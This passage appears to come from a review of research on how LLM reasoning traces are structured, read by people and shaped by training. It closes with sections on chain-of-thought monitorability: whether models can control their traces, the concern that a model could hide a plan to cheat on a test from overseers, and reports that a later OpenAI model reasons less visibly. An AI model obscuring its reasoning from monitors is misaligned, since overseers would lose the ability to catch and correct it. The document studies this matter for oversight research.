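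The team also recorded 1,346 accounts of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems that 15 of the models also solved. Ten of these were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages but is attentive in person. A participant and a small model, Olmo 3 7B, both concluded that the friends had different communication styles. The participant used 285 words and reasoned partly by reflecting on why prompt replies mattered to them, while the model used 744 words and analysed the situation step by step as an outside observer.

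This difference was typical. Models showed nearly every element that people did, and showed most of them more often, even after adjusting for length. People more often considered the wider situation and their own limits. But these texts are an imperfect basis for comparing how people and models think, because people leave many practised steps unsaid when they think aloud, while a model has to write a step down to build on it.

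The contrast between right and wrong answers is less open to this objection, because it compares each group only with itself. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of human records was 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models, the difference was only 0.18, so by GPT-4.1's scoring their wrong reasoning was almost as coherent as their right reasoning.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also found that models often start to build a solution before they have worked out what the problem involves. The most common first element was reasoning forward from the given facts, which opened 36% of traces on problems with a fixed procedure and 45% of those on diagnosis problems. The pattern most closely tied to success began by picking out the relevant details.

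The researchers built this successful pattern one element at a time, choosing at each point the one most strongly associated with success. The pattern is therefore a composite, and few traces, if any, may have followed it in full. It also varied with the task. On the ten story problems, the successful patterns of both people and models began by reasoning forward, presumably because a short word problem leaves little to work out before the first calculation.

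### Whether checking goes with right answers

The studies disagree most clearly about checking:

| Study | Pattern in right answers | Pattern in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Less review, in most models | More review |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | A larger share of verification | Verification straight after exploration |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Evaluation straight after applying a procedure | Switching between analysis and evaluation |
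| Li, Kargupta and colleagues | More verification | Much less verification |

The disagreement comes partly from differing definitions. Feng and colleagues' "review" includes rereading the question and returning to an earlier point, which a model may do because it is stuck. The other labels mostly cover judgements about whether a result is right.

The studies also differ in which traces they compare. A model can verify a result only after reaching one, which happens sooner on easy questions. When researchers pool easy and hard questions, verification can therefore correlate with correct answers even if it never corrects a mistake. Only Feng and colleagues compared a model's traces for the same question. The matched traces of Li, Kargupta and colleagues combine three types of problem, and the models verified far less on open-ended cases than on story problems. Any difference in accuracy between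 the types could also produce a correlation between verification and correctness.

Even within that study, backtracking was associated with right answers on the 30 shared problems but with wrong answers on problems with a fixed procedure in the larger collection. A developer who rewarded or penalized backtracking based on one of these results could easily make a model worse. The studies agree that longer traces are more often wrong, but a length limit could still do harm by stopping a model before it corrects an error.

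### Different structures for different tasks

The common progression from reading to calculating to checking comes mostly from mathematics. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also labelled traces from two other tasks, with 250 questions each. When the model had to decide whether an argument was logically valid, analysis and interpretation replaced applying a procedure, which is the main activity in the middle of a mathematics trace. When it had to choose the correct order of adjectives, it began by recalling the rules and analysing the options. Evaluation was common in the middle of both kinds of trace because the task itself was to judge something, but it still increased towards the end, as in mathematics.

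These profiles show that models already vary the structure of their reasoning with the task, but not that this improves accuracy. Li, Kargupta and colleagues tested this by turning the successful patterns into instructions. For each of 11 types of problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the pattern as a plan in ordinary language. For dilemmas, the plan was to identify the conflicting positions, think of possible resolutions, and then work out the consequences of each. The researchers gave the model the plan before the question, whereas in Self-Discover the model had to devise its own.

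They tested 15 open models on 50 problems of each type. Half were problems that the model had originally solved and half were ones it had got wrong, so the test could detect harm as well as benefit. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Models (five per group) | All 11 types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 | −4.0 |
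| Middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 | −6.0 |
| Weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −7.2 |

Well-structured problems have clear goals and known methods, while ill-structured ones are dilemmas, design tasks and case analyses. The strongest models gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, nearly all of it from dilemmas and case analyses. They gained only 2 points on design tasks.

The weakest models lost accuracy overall, which the researchers attribute to the effort of following a plan and solving the problem at the same time. The effect could differ greatly by problem type. Hermes 3 8B, one of the weakest models, gained 21 points on ill-structured problems and lost 23 on well-structured ones. The models in the strongest group had 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the test does not show whether the leading models of late 2026 would benefit from such plans or already make them unprompted.

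Because the researchers changed the prompt and measured the result, this is better evidence than an association. But dilemmas have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 judged "accuracy" on them by comparing each response with a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the plans. A plan might therefore raise the score by making responses more like Claude's, without improving the reasoning. This could help explain why the gains were largest on dilemmas, but it cannot explain the gains on well-structured problems, most of which had answers that the judge could check.

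The main comparison was also between a plan and no plan. To test whether the structure has to suit the task, researchers would need to give models a plan for another type of problem, or general advice of the same length.

On logic puzzles, the plans lowered accuracy in all three groups, by 5.7 points on average, even though they came from successful traces on the same type of puzzle. A pattern that is common in successful reasoning can therefore still lower accuracy when a model is instructed to follow it.

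## Studies of people reading rationales

A plan that helps a model solve a problem may not help a person follow the solution. Liking a rationale, trusting it and catching its mistakes do not always go together. In the garden example, a reader might find the six steps clear and rightly trust the total of £125, yet miss the wrong subtraction in step 4.

Most participants in the studies below were students or crowd workers hired through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. The rationales came from models released between about 2023 and mid-2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

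### What a preference vote measures

Developers often compare models by asking people to choose between two responses and counting the votes, but a vote does not show the reason for the choice. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, looked for the reasons by scoring responses on twelve attributes: correctness, arithmetic accuracy, completeness, informativeness, conciseness, repetition, grammar, plausibility, faithfulness, invented information, consistency within the rationale, and consistency with the question.

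The researchers used votes on 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and on 80 from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Three language models scored the responses, and three of the researchers scored a sample. For each question set and each scorer or group of scorers, the researchers trained a program to predict the votes from the attributes. They then used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each attribute contributed to the program's predictions.

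Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight analyses, completeness and informativeness in seven each, and plausibility in five. In two of its seven, informativeness counted against a response. The researchers define plausibility as whether a rationale sounds right, regardless of whether it is true, so voters can favor a rationale that is persuasive but wrong. The result for correctness does not show that people checked the steps, because the attribute also covers the final answer, and voters could have picked the response with the right answer without reading the rest closely.

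### Formats that people can correct

*What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of rationale formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo read a passage, wrote a rationale in one of five formats, and answered a question using only that rationale. The researchers then took questions that the model had answered wrongly with all five formats, 98 from Quoref (a general reading test) and 111 from PubMedQA (a test about medical research).

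Crowd workers explained where each rationale went wrong and how to fix it, without giving away the answer. The model then revised the rationale and answered again. The last two columns show how often the new answer was right. Only crowd workers who worked in healthcare could take the medical questions.

| Format | Contents | Quotes the passage | Quoref | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | Relevant sentences, with pronouns explained | Yes | 29.7% | 15.0% |
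| Annotated report | Quoted phrases, each with an inference in free text | Yes | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| Procedure | A plan made of fixed operations, such as finding a sentence | Yes | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Subquestions | Smaller questions and their answers | No | 36.5% | 14.3% |
| Decision tree | Yes-or-no subquestions, including branches not taken | No | 37.5% | 17.1% |

On Quoref, the four formats that show the model's reasoning did about equally well; a difference of a point or two amounts to only one question. Quotations alone did worse. On the medical questions, the procedure did worst, perhaps because its operations were too rigid. For example, one worker's objection that a study had no control group is easy to add to free text but hard to express as one of the fixed operations.

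Workers found marked-up quotations the easiest format to give feedback on, but this did not make their feedback more effective. In the medical set, the model followed the feedback in 71% of rationales with marked-up quotations, more than in any other format, but only 15% of its new answers were right. Workers took about 380 seconds to give feedback on a medical rationale with marked-up quotations and 490 seconds on one in the form of a decision tree.

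In a second study, 40 people rated rationales from Quoref and 44 rated rationales from PubMedQA. The annotated report was one of the two best formats for understanding and trust on both datasets. When Malaviya and colleagues asked which properties mattered most, people chose quotations from the passage and depth of reasoning.

The annotated report therefore did best overall of the five formats, although the model sometimes invented quotations when it revised a rationale. All the answers in the second study were correct, so its ratings do not show whether people would also have trusted an annotated report that led to a wrong answer.

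### Finding the faulty step

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 125 undergraduates could find errors. Each student checked ten solutions to GSM8K problems in one of four layouts, deciding whether each solution was correct and, if not, naming the faulty step. The layouts presented the same steps as plain text, as highlighted text, as lines resembling code, or as a graph with arrows from each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

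| Layout | Right verdict | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers were significantly more accurate with all three interactive layouts than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy. The accuracy of their verdicts did not differ significantly among the three, and the time they took did not differ significantly between any two layouts. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error.

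Nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who rejected all of them would have been right 90% of the time, more than the average for any layout. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually be wrong. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence on whether the interactive layouts also made people reject correct solutions.

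The interactive layouts also added a summary of the problem, a colour for each quantity and buttons for moving through the solution. Any of these may explain the gain, rather than the graph or the code-like lines themselves. Students were most satisfied with the graph, found the code-like layout most engaging and most wanted to study with highlighted text, so their preferences did not simply follow accuracy.

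Long reasoning traces are harder to present. *ReTrace* tested two interactive layouts for DeepSeek-R1's traces, a set of nested blocks and a timeline, on 18 people who also worked with the raw text. The median score for summarising the model's strategy was 1.5 out of 2 with either layout, compared with 1.0 for raw text. The nested blocks also lowered the median workload rating from 20.5 to 12.5 out of 100, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the interactive layouts to raw text.

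Neither layout saved a significant amount of time or helped people judge whether the answer was right. Of the 18, 17 judged it correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough to check without the trace, so there was almost no room for improvement.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a newer interface that marks suspected errors and shows how they spread to later steps. This could save readers from searching for errors themselves, but it could also make them less alert to errors that the software misses.

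### Mistakes that readers miss

Some mistakes in rationales are much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers a picture and description of one social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a rationale written by GPT-4V. The researchers left some rationales intact and edited others to remove a needed step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. Workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

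| Rationale | Workers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Workers overlooked missing steps most often. Some of the 39.4% were probably false alarms, since 15.5% of workers reported an error in sound rationales. Missing steps were also the most common error in the unedited rationales that Park and colleagues collected from six models.

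Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) and was lower among workers who reported an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues see this as a sign that people trust flawed reasoning when they like its conclusion. But careful readers would also produce a negative correlation, because they would trust a rationale less after finding a mistake in it. People who disagreed with a moral verdict may also have been quicker to call the reasoning wrong.

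The effect of tone is clearer evidence that trust and error-finding can change independently. Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" made workers less likely to report an error but had no significant effect on their agreement or trust, so a survey measuring only trust would have missed this difference.

### Trusting an answer that is hard to check

Readers depend most on a rationale when they cannot solve the problem themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this with problems from an Indian entrance exam for engineering students. They recruited 125 high-school graduates through Prolific, in five groups of 25, and paid them a bonus for each correct judgement. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. What they saw alongside the answer depended on their group:

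| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, only the one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

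People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. The format is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference from showing the answer alone could easily be due to chance. Overall, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either arguments on both sides or the full trace, and 53.8% with the answer alone.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of answers whose traces they found helpful and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 36% and 67% for traces they found unhelpful. They most often called the one-sided argument helpful, although they accepted the largest number of wrong answers with it. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

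### Readable traces and useful training data

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the rationales that train models best are also the easiest to follow. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about overlapping events, such as where else a person worked while employed by a certain university.

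The training rationales were DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short rationales from a rule-based program that named the type of question and picked out the relevant fact. Three of the four models answered most accurately when trained on R1's traces. The program's rationales did worse than the summaries and explanations.

The researchers also had 100 Prolific workers, 25 for each type of rationale, read five examples and rate them from 1 to 5. The same team's *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) gives the full ratings, which include:

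| Rationale | Easy to follow | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Rule-based rationale | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The best training data was therefore the hardest to read. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the workers gave whole-number ratings.) The types differ greatly in length and content, so the study does not show that a readable layout makes a rationale worse for training. Ding and colleagues' experiment with traces rewritten in a more readable order is better evidence of that effect.

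A rationale that would mislead a reader can still be useful for training. Qwen3-1.7B got 63.9% of answers right after training on rule-based rationales that cited the wrong fact, compared with 52.9% after training on rationales that cited the right fact and 60.3% after training on answers alone. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the wrong facts lowered accuracy slightly. Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing separate explanations for readers, so that developers can choose training traces solely to improve the accuracy of the model's answers.

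### Following the text and following the model

A reader who understands every sentence of a trace may still misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for easy GSM8K problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the removed one.

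Eighty Prolific workers with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences a marked sentence in a trace depended on. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a background in science or technology. On the 25 questions where at least half of the workers agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

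However, the test counts a sentence as depending on an earlier one if removing the earlier one changes what the model writes next, even when there is no logical dependence. In one question, the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", which a reader would naturally trace to the sentence that gives the length of a sprint. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model began to plan its solution instead.

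The low scores therefore show that people cannot reliably tell from a trace what made the model write each sentence, not that they misunderstood the mathematics or would have missed a wrong calculation. Workers chose correctly more often for DeepSeek-R1 (38% of the time) than for Qwen3 (21%).

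## The layout of reasoning in released models

In their study, Levy and colleagues showed readers traces from two released models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The look of such traces is partly a by-product of training and partly the developer's choice. DeepSeek has described its choices in unusual detail.

### How DeepSeek shaped R1's traces

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering. The reasoning must go inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The researchers specified nothing else because they wanted to see how the model would learn to reason without guidance.

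Two rewards with equal weight supported this template:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy reward is the usual 1 or 0, while the format reward depends on the tags, not on the quality of the reasoning between them. Under GRPO, the format reward stops affecting what the model learns once all 16 attempts at a question use the tags.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, probably because its base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages. DeepSeek therefore began training R1 by fine-tuning the base model on thousands of more readable traces. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote more of them in the same style and translated the reasoning into the language of the question, and people then checked the results.

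The rewriting also led R1 to use "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek made this change because users find such reasoning more engaging, but it acknowledges that the style may lead them to trust the model more than they should. It also attributes the lively style to its own design choices, not to human-like intelligence.

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added another reward to keep the model to one language:

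language consistency = words in the target language / all words

If the target language is English, a trace with 450 English words out of 500 scores 0.9. This is mild pressure compared with the reward for accuracy. Leaving the format reward aside, a right answer after a half-English, half-Chinese trace gets 1.5, while a wrong answer after an entirely English trace gets 1.

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on, whereas with it the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics, and did slightly worce in coding. DeepSeek accepted the weaker coding performance to make the traces readable, but did not report the same comparison for R1.

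The scores at each stage of R1's training give a rough idea of what the whole redesign cost:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after fine-tuning on readable traces | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

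Readability does not explain the fall to 59.0% on the AIME, because R1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning at that stage, while R1-Zero had finished its own. The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on three of these tests but still scored lower on GPQA Diamond. The two models' training differed in too many ways to attribute that gap to the layout. DeepSeek does concede that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human habits of thought would limit.

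For a later round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 traces with correct answers, after filtering out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. R1's traces are in plain prose partly because of this filter, so their style is not evidence that the model reasons better in prose than in code.

R1 also writes a textbook-style solution after its exploratory trace, and users can read both. For the training examples, DeepSeek-V3 wrote these solutions from the traces, with instructions to show the key steps, avoid colloquial language and add no new reasoning.

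### Separate channels and summaries

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a more elaborate layout. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format called harmony, in which the model labels each message with one of three channels:

| Channel | Contents | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The reasoning trace, and most calls to the built-in browser and Python tools | The model itself and the software that runs it |
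| Commentary | Calls to functions that a developer has added, and sometimes a plan of action | Software for the calls, the user for the plan |
| Final | The answer | The user |

A single response can combine several formats. In an example from OpenAI's guide to the harmony format (2025), a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a terse note in the analysis channel that it needs to use the weather function. It then writes the city's name as a JSON record in the commentary channel and waits for the result. A developer who needs a guarantee that the answer itself is valid JSON still has to enforce a grammar.

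Once the model has given a final answer, the developer should remove the trace before the user's next message. If the user then asks why the model took a certain step, the context contains the earlier answer but not the trace, so the model has to construct a new explanation. But if a trace leads to a function call, the developer should keep it until the model has finished the task.

OpenAI advises developers not to show the analysis channel to users without filtering, moderating or summarising it, because the traces can contain invented information and language that breaks the company's safety policies. This is partly because OpenAI did not directly reward or penalise the models for what they wrote in the traces, a choice it made so that developers could use the traces for monitoring. DeepSeek did directly reward or penalise R1 for its traces, through both the language reward and a safety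 reward that judged the trace along with the answer.

Some companies do not release raw traces. OpenAI began showing summaries instead with o1, and *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the APIs for Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o-series still did not provide raw traces. A summary can be easier to follow, but it has its own layout and does not show how often the model changed direction or how long it spent on a dead end. Outside researchers who study these patterns therefore depend heavily on open models.

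### Asking for a different layout

Developers who use gpt-oss can control the length of a trace by setting the reasoning level to low, medium or high. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b answered 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% of AIME 2025 questions correctly at the three levels, and 67.1%, 73.1% and 80.1% of GPQA Diamond questions. OpenAI trained the models to respond to this setting, but other requests about the trace work much less well.

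Kwon and colleagues tested such requests on 300 questions from GSM8K, two mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each question came with one of six types of instruction:

| Type | Example of what the trace has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Use only Chinese | 52 |
| Word limit | Stay under 80 words | 53 |
| Disclaimer | End with an exact sentence stating that an AI produced the reasoning | 49 |
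| JSON | Put the reasoning in JSON | 47 |
| Capitals | Use English in capital letters only | 43 |
| Punctuation | Use no commas | 56 |

The researchers chose most of these types for their practical uses. A person who reads little English may want the reasoning in another language, and an engineer may want JSON that a program can process. The researchers included the last two types as simpler tests of control.

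Six open models then received the same instructions in two versions. One version applied to the hidden trace, while the other told the model to write out its reasoning in the visible response and applied the instruction there. Because both versions concern the form of reasoning, the difficulty of reasoning in capitals, for example, cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

On average, the models followed 57.3% of the instructions in their visible responses and 15.6% in their traces. The largest Qwen3 model did best in both, at 78.7% and 25.0%. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals when asked to, although gpt-oss-120b followed the JSON instruction 75% of the time in its visible responses.

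Even 15.6% overstates how often the models followed instructions. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, which a model might well have used anyway. The researchers also set the word limits so that gpt-oss-120b, usually the briefest of the six models, would meet them about 20% of the time without any instruction. A model that ignored every request and always reasoned in English could still score around 8%.

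Language was the only type on which some models clearly did well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%, while the lowest score was about 27%, which a model would get by always using English. DeepSeek had warned that R1 might reason in English when a question was in a language other than English or Chinese. The perfect score suggests that an explicit request can overcome this tendency, perhaps because DeepSeek had rewarded the model for keeping to one language.

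Models also followed fewer instructions on question sets they found harder. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78 across the six models and remained positive after the researchers controlled for trace length. However, each model's correlation is based on only five question sets, which also differ in subject.

A user who needs reasoning in a set format can ask for it in the visible response, where the model is far more likely to use that format than in its reasoning trace. But the model may already have reached its answer in the trace, in which case the formatted reasoning is only an explanation written afterwards.

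### The effects of size, training and length

In March 2026, a larger test called CoT-Control gave similar results for more models, including closed ones. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem in science, general knowledge, programming or tool use with an instruction about the trace. The instruction might be to write only in lowercase, add a certain word to every sentence, or avoid a word closely related to the problem.

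The 13 reasoning models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of these instructions in their traces and, as in ReasonIF, followed instructions more often in their answers. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), a later version of the research, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as solving a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome".

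The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so they had not simply misunderstood the instructions.

Three factors affected compliance:

- **Size.** In two families of open models, larger models complied somewhat more often, though the effect became weaker among the largest.
- **Training.** Reinforcement learning reduced compliance. In a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, which its developers trained on mathematics, it fell by a factor of more than ten over the course of training.
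- **Length.** Models complied less often when the researchers let them reason for longer.

Models may comply less often in longer traces partly because each additional sentence is another chance to use a forbidden word. If a model has a 99% chance of avoiding the word in any one sentence, it will avoid it throughout a 10-sentence trace 90% of the time, but throughout a 200-sentence trace only 13% of the time. Reinforcement learning usually makes traces longer, so it could also reduce compliance in this way.

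Reasoning training may also make models less likely to follow instructions in general. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues) found that models trained on long rationales or with reinforcement learning often followed instructions less well on mathematics problems, especially when they wrote at length. A general decline cannot be the whole explanation, because the models tested in ReasonIF followed instructions much more often in their visible responses than in their reasoning. Kwon and colleagues suggest that developers reward right answers and give little attention to the traces. OpenAI's researchers say they do not yet understand the cause.

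### The same first word

The rigidity of some traces is visible from the first word. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, measured the probability that two open models give to each possible first token of a trace when the prompt contains no instruction about its form:

| First token | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Okay | 99.89% | 99.52% |
| Okay or Alright | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

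A comma followed "Okay" in every trace the researchers sampled. The wording after the comma varied more, though it was often a stock phrase such as "let's see". Traces from the much larger GLM-5.2 were less uniform, but 78% of them began with "The question".

DeepSeek's published training examples for R1 have similar openings. The trace for a mathematics problem begins with "Alright", and those for a programming task and a poem begin with "Okay". These openings, which carry no information about the problem, show that a model's traces can share a layout even when the tasks are unrelated.

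### Two views of rigid traces

Kwon and colleagues consider this rigidity a defect. They argue that users should be able to control how a model reasons as well as what it answers, for example to stay within a budget or to fit the trace into other software. They also expect this control to make models safer. A program could check a trace written as JSON steps for logical errors, and a required format might make it harder for a model to hide a shortcut.

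OpenAI's researchers find the same results reassuring. Overseers check traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test, and this works only while the traces remain informative. A model that cannot avoid one word on request probably cannot remove evidence of a plan either. When the researchers told models that someone was monitoring their traces, compliance rose only slightly.

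Both groups measure how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning trace, but Kwon and colleagues have in mind a user who wants a clearer trace, while OpenAI has in mind a model that might make its trace less revealing. It is uncertain how closely the ability to clarify a trace is related to the ability to obscure one. OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks are a proxy, since a better test would need a model that was pursuing a harmful goal of its own accord. Leaving out a relevant word is closer to concealment than writing in lowercase, which hides nothing.

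Rigidity alone also does not make a trace informative, because a trace that ignores instructions can still be unfaithful, as can a JSON trace that passes every check.

A developer can partly meet both demands by using separate channels, leaving the raw trace unaltered for overseers and giving users a summary or visible explanation in whatever form they need. This does not help a user who wants the reasoning itself to follow a set form.

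### What OpenAI disclosed in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI promised to report how well its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, could control their reasoning traces. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a section on this in the chapter on monitorability. Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm.

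The results were much less reassuring than those in March. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-6 Astra followed 60.9% of instructions in its traces, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also states in its safety overview that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease", which held at most output lengths.

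Forkast describes Astra's traces as significantly less legible and links this to recurrent depth. This technique generally involves running some of a model's layers several times before it produces the next token, so the model relies less on written steps for computational depth. Constantin (2026) similarly reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

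These are separate changes, although both make oversight harder. A trace can be easy to read but omit much of the reasoning, or contain all of it in a form that people cannot follow. A monitorability score does not distinguish between these problems, and it gives little information about how the steps are laid out.

In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined how such changes arise in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better base models and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its control over the trace. In March, OpenAI had instead described a decline in control with reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards. Both measures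 are imperfect guides to monitorability, but the researchers expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.
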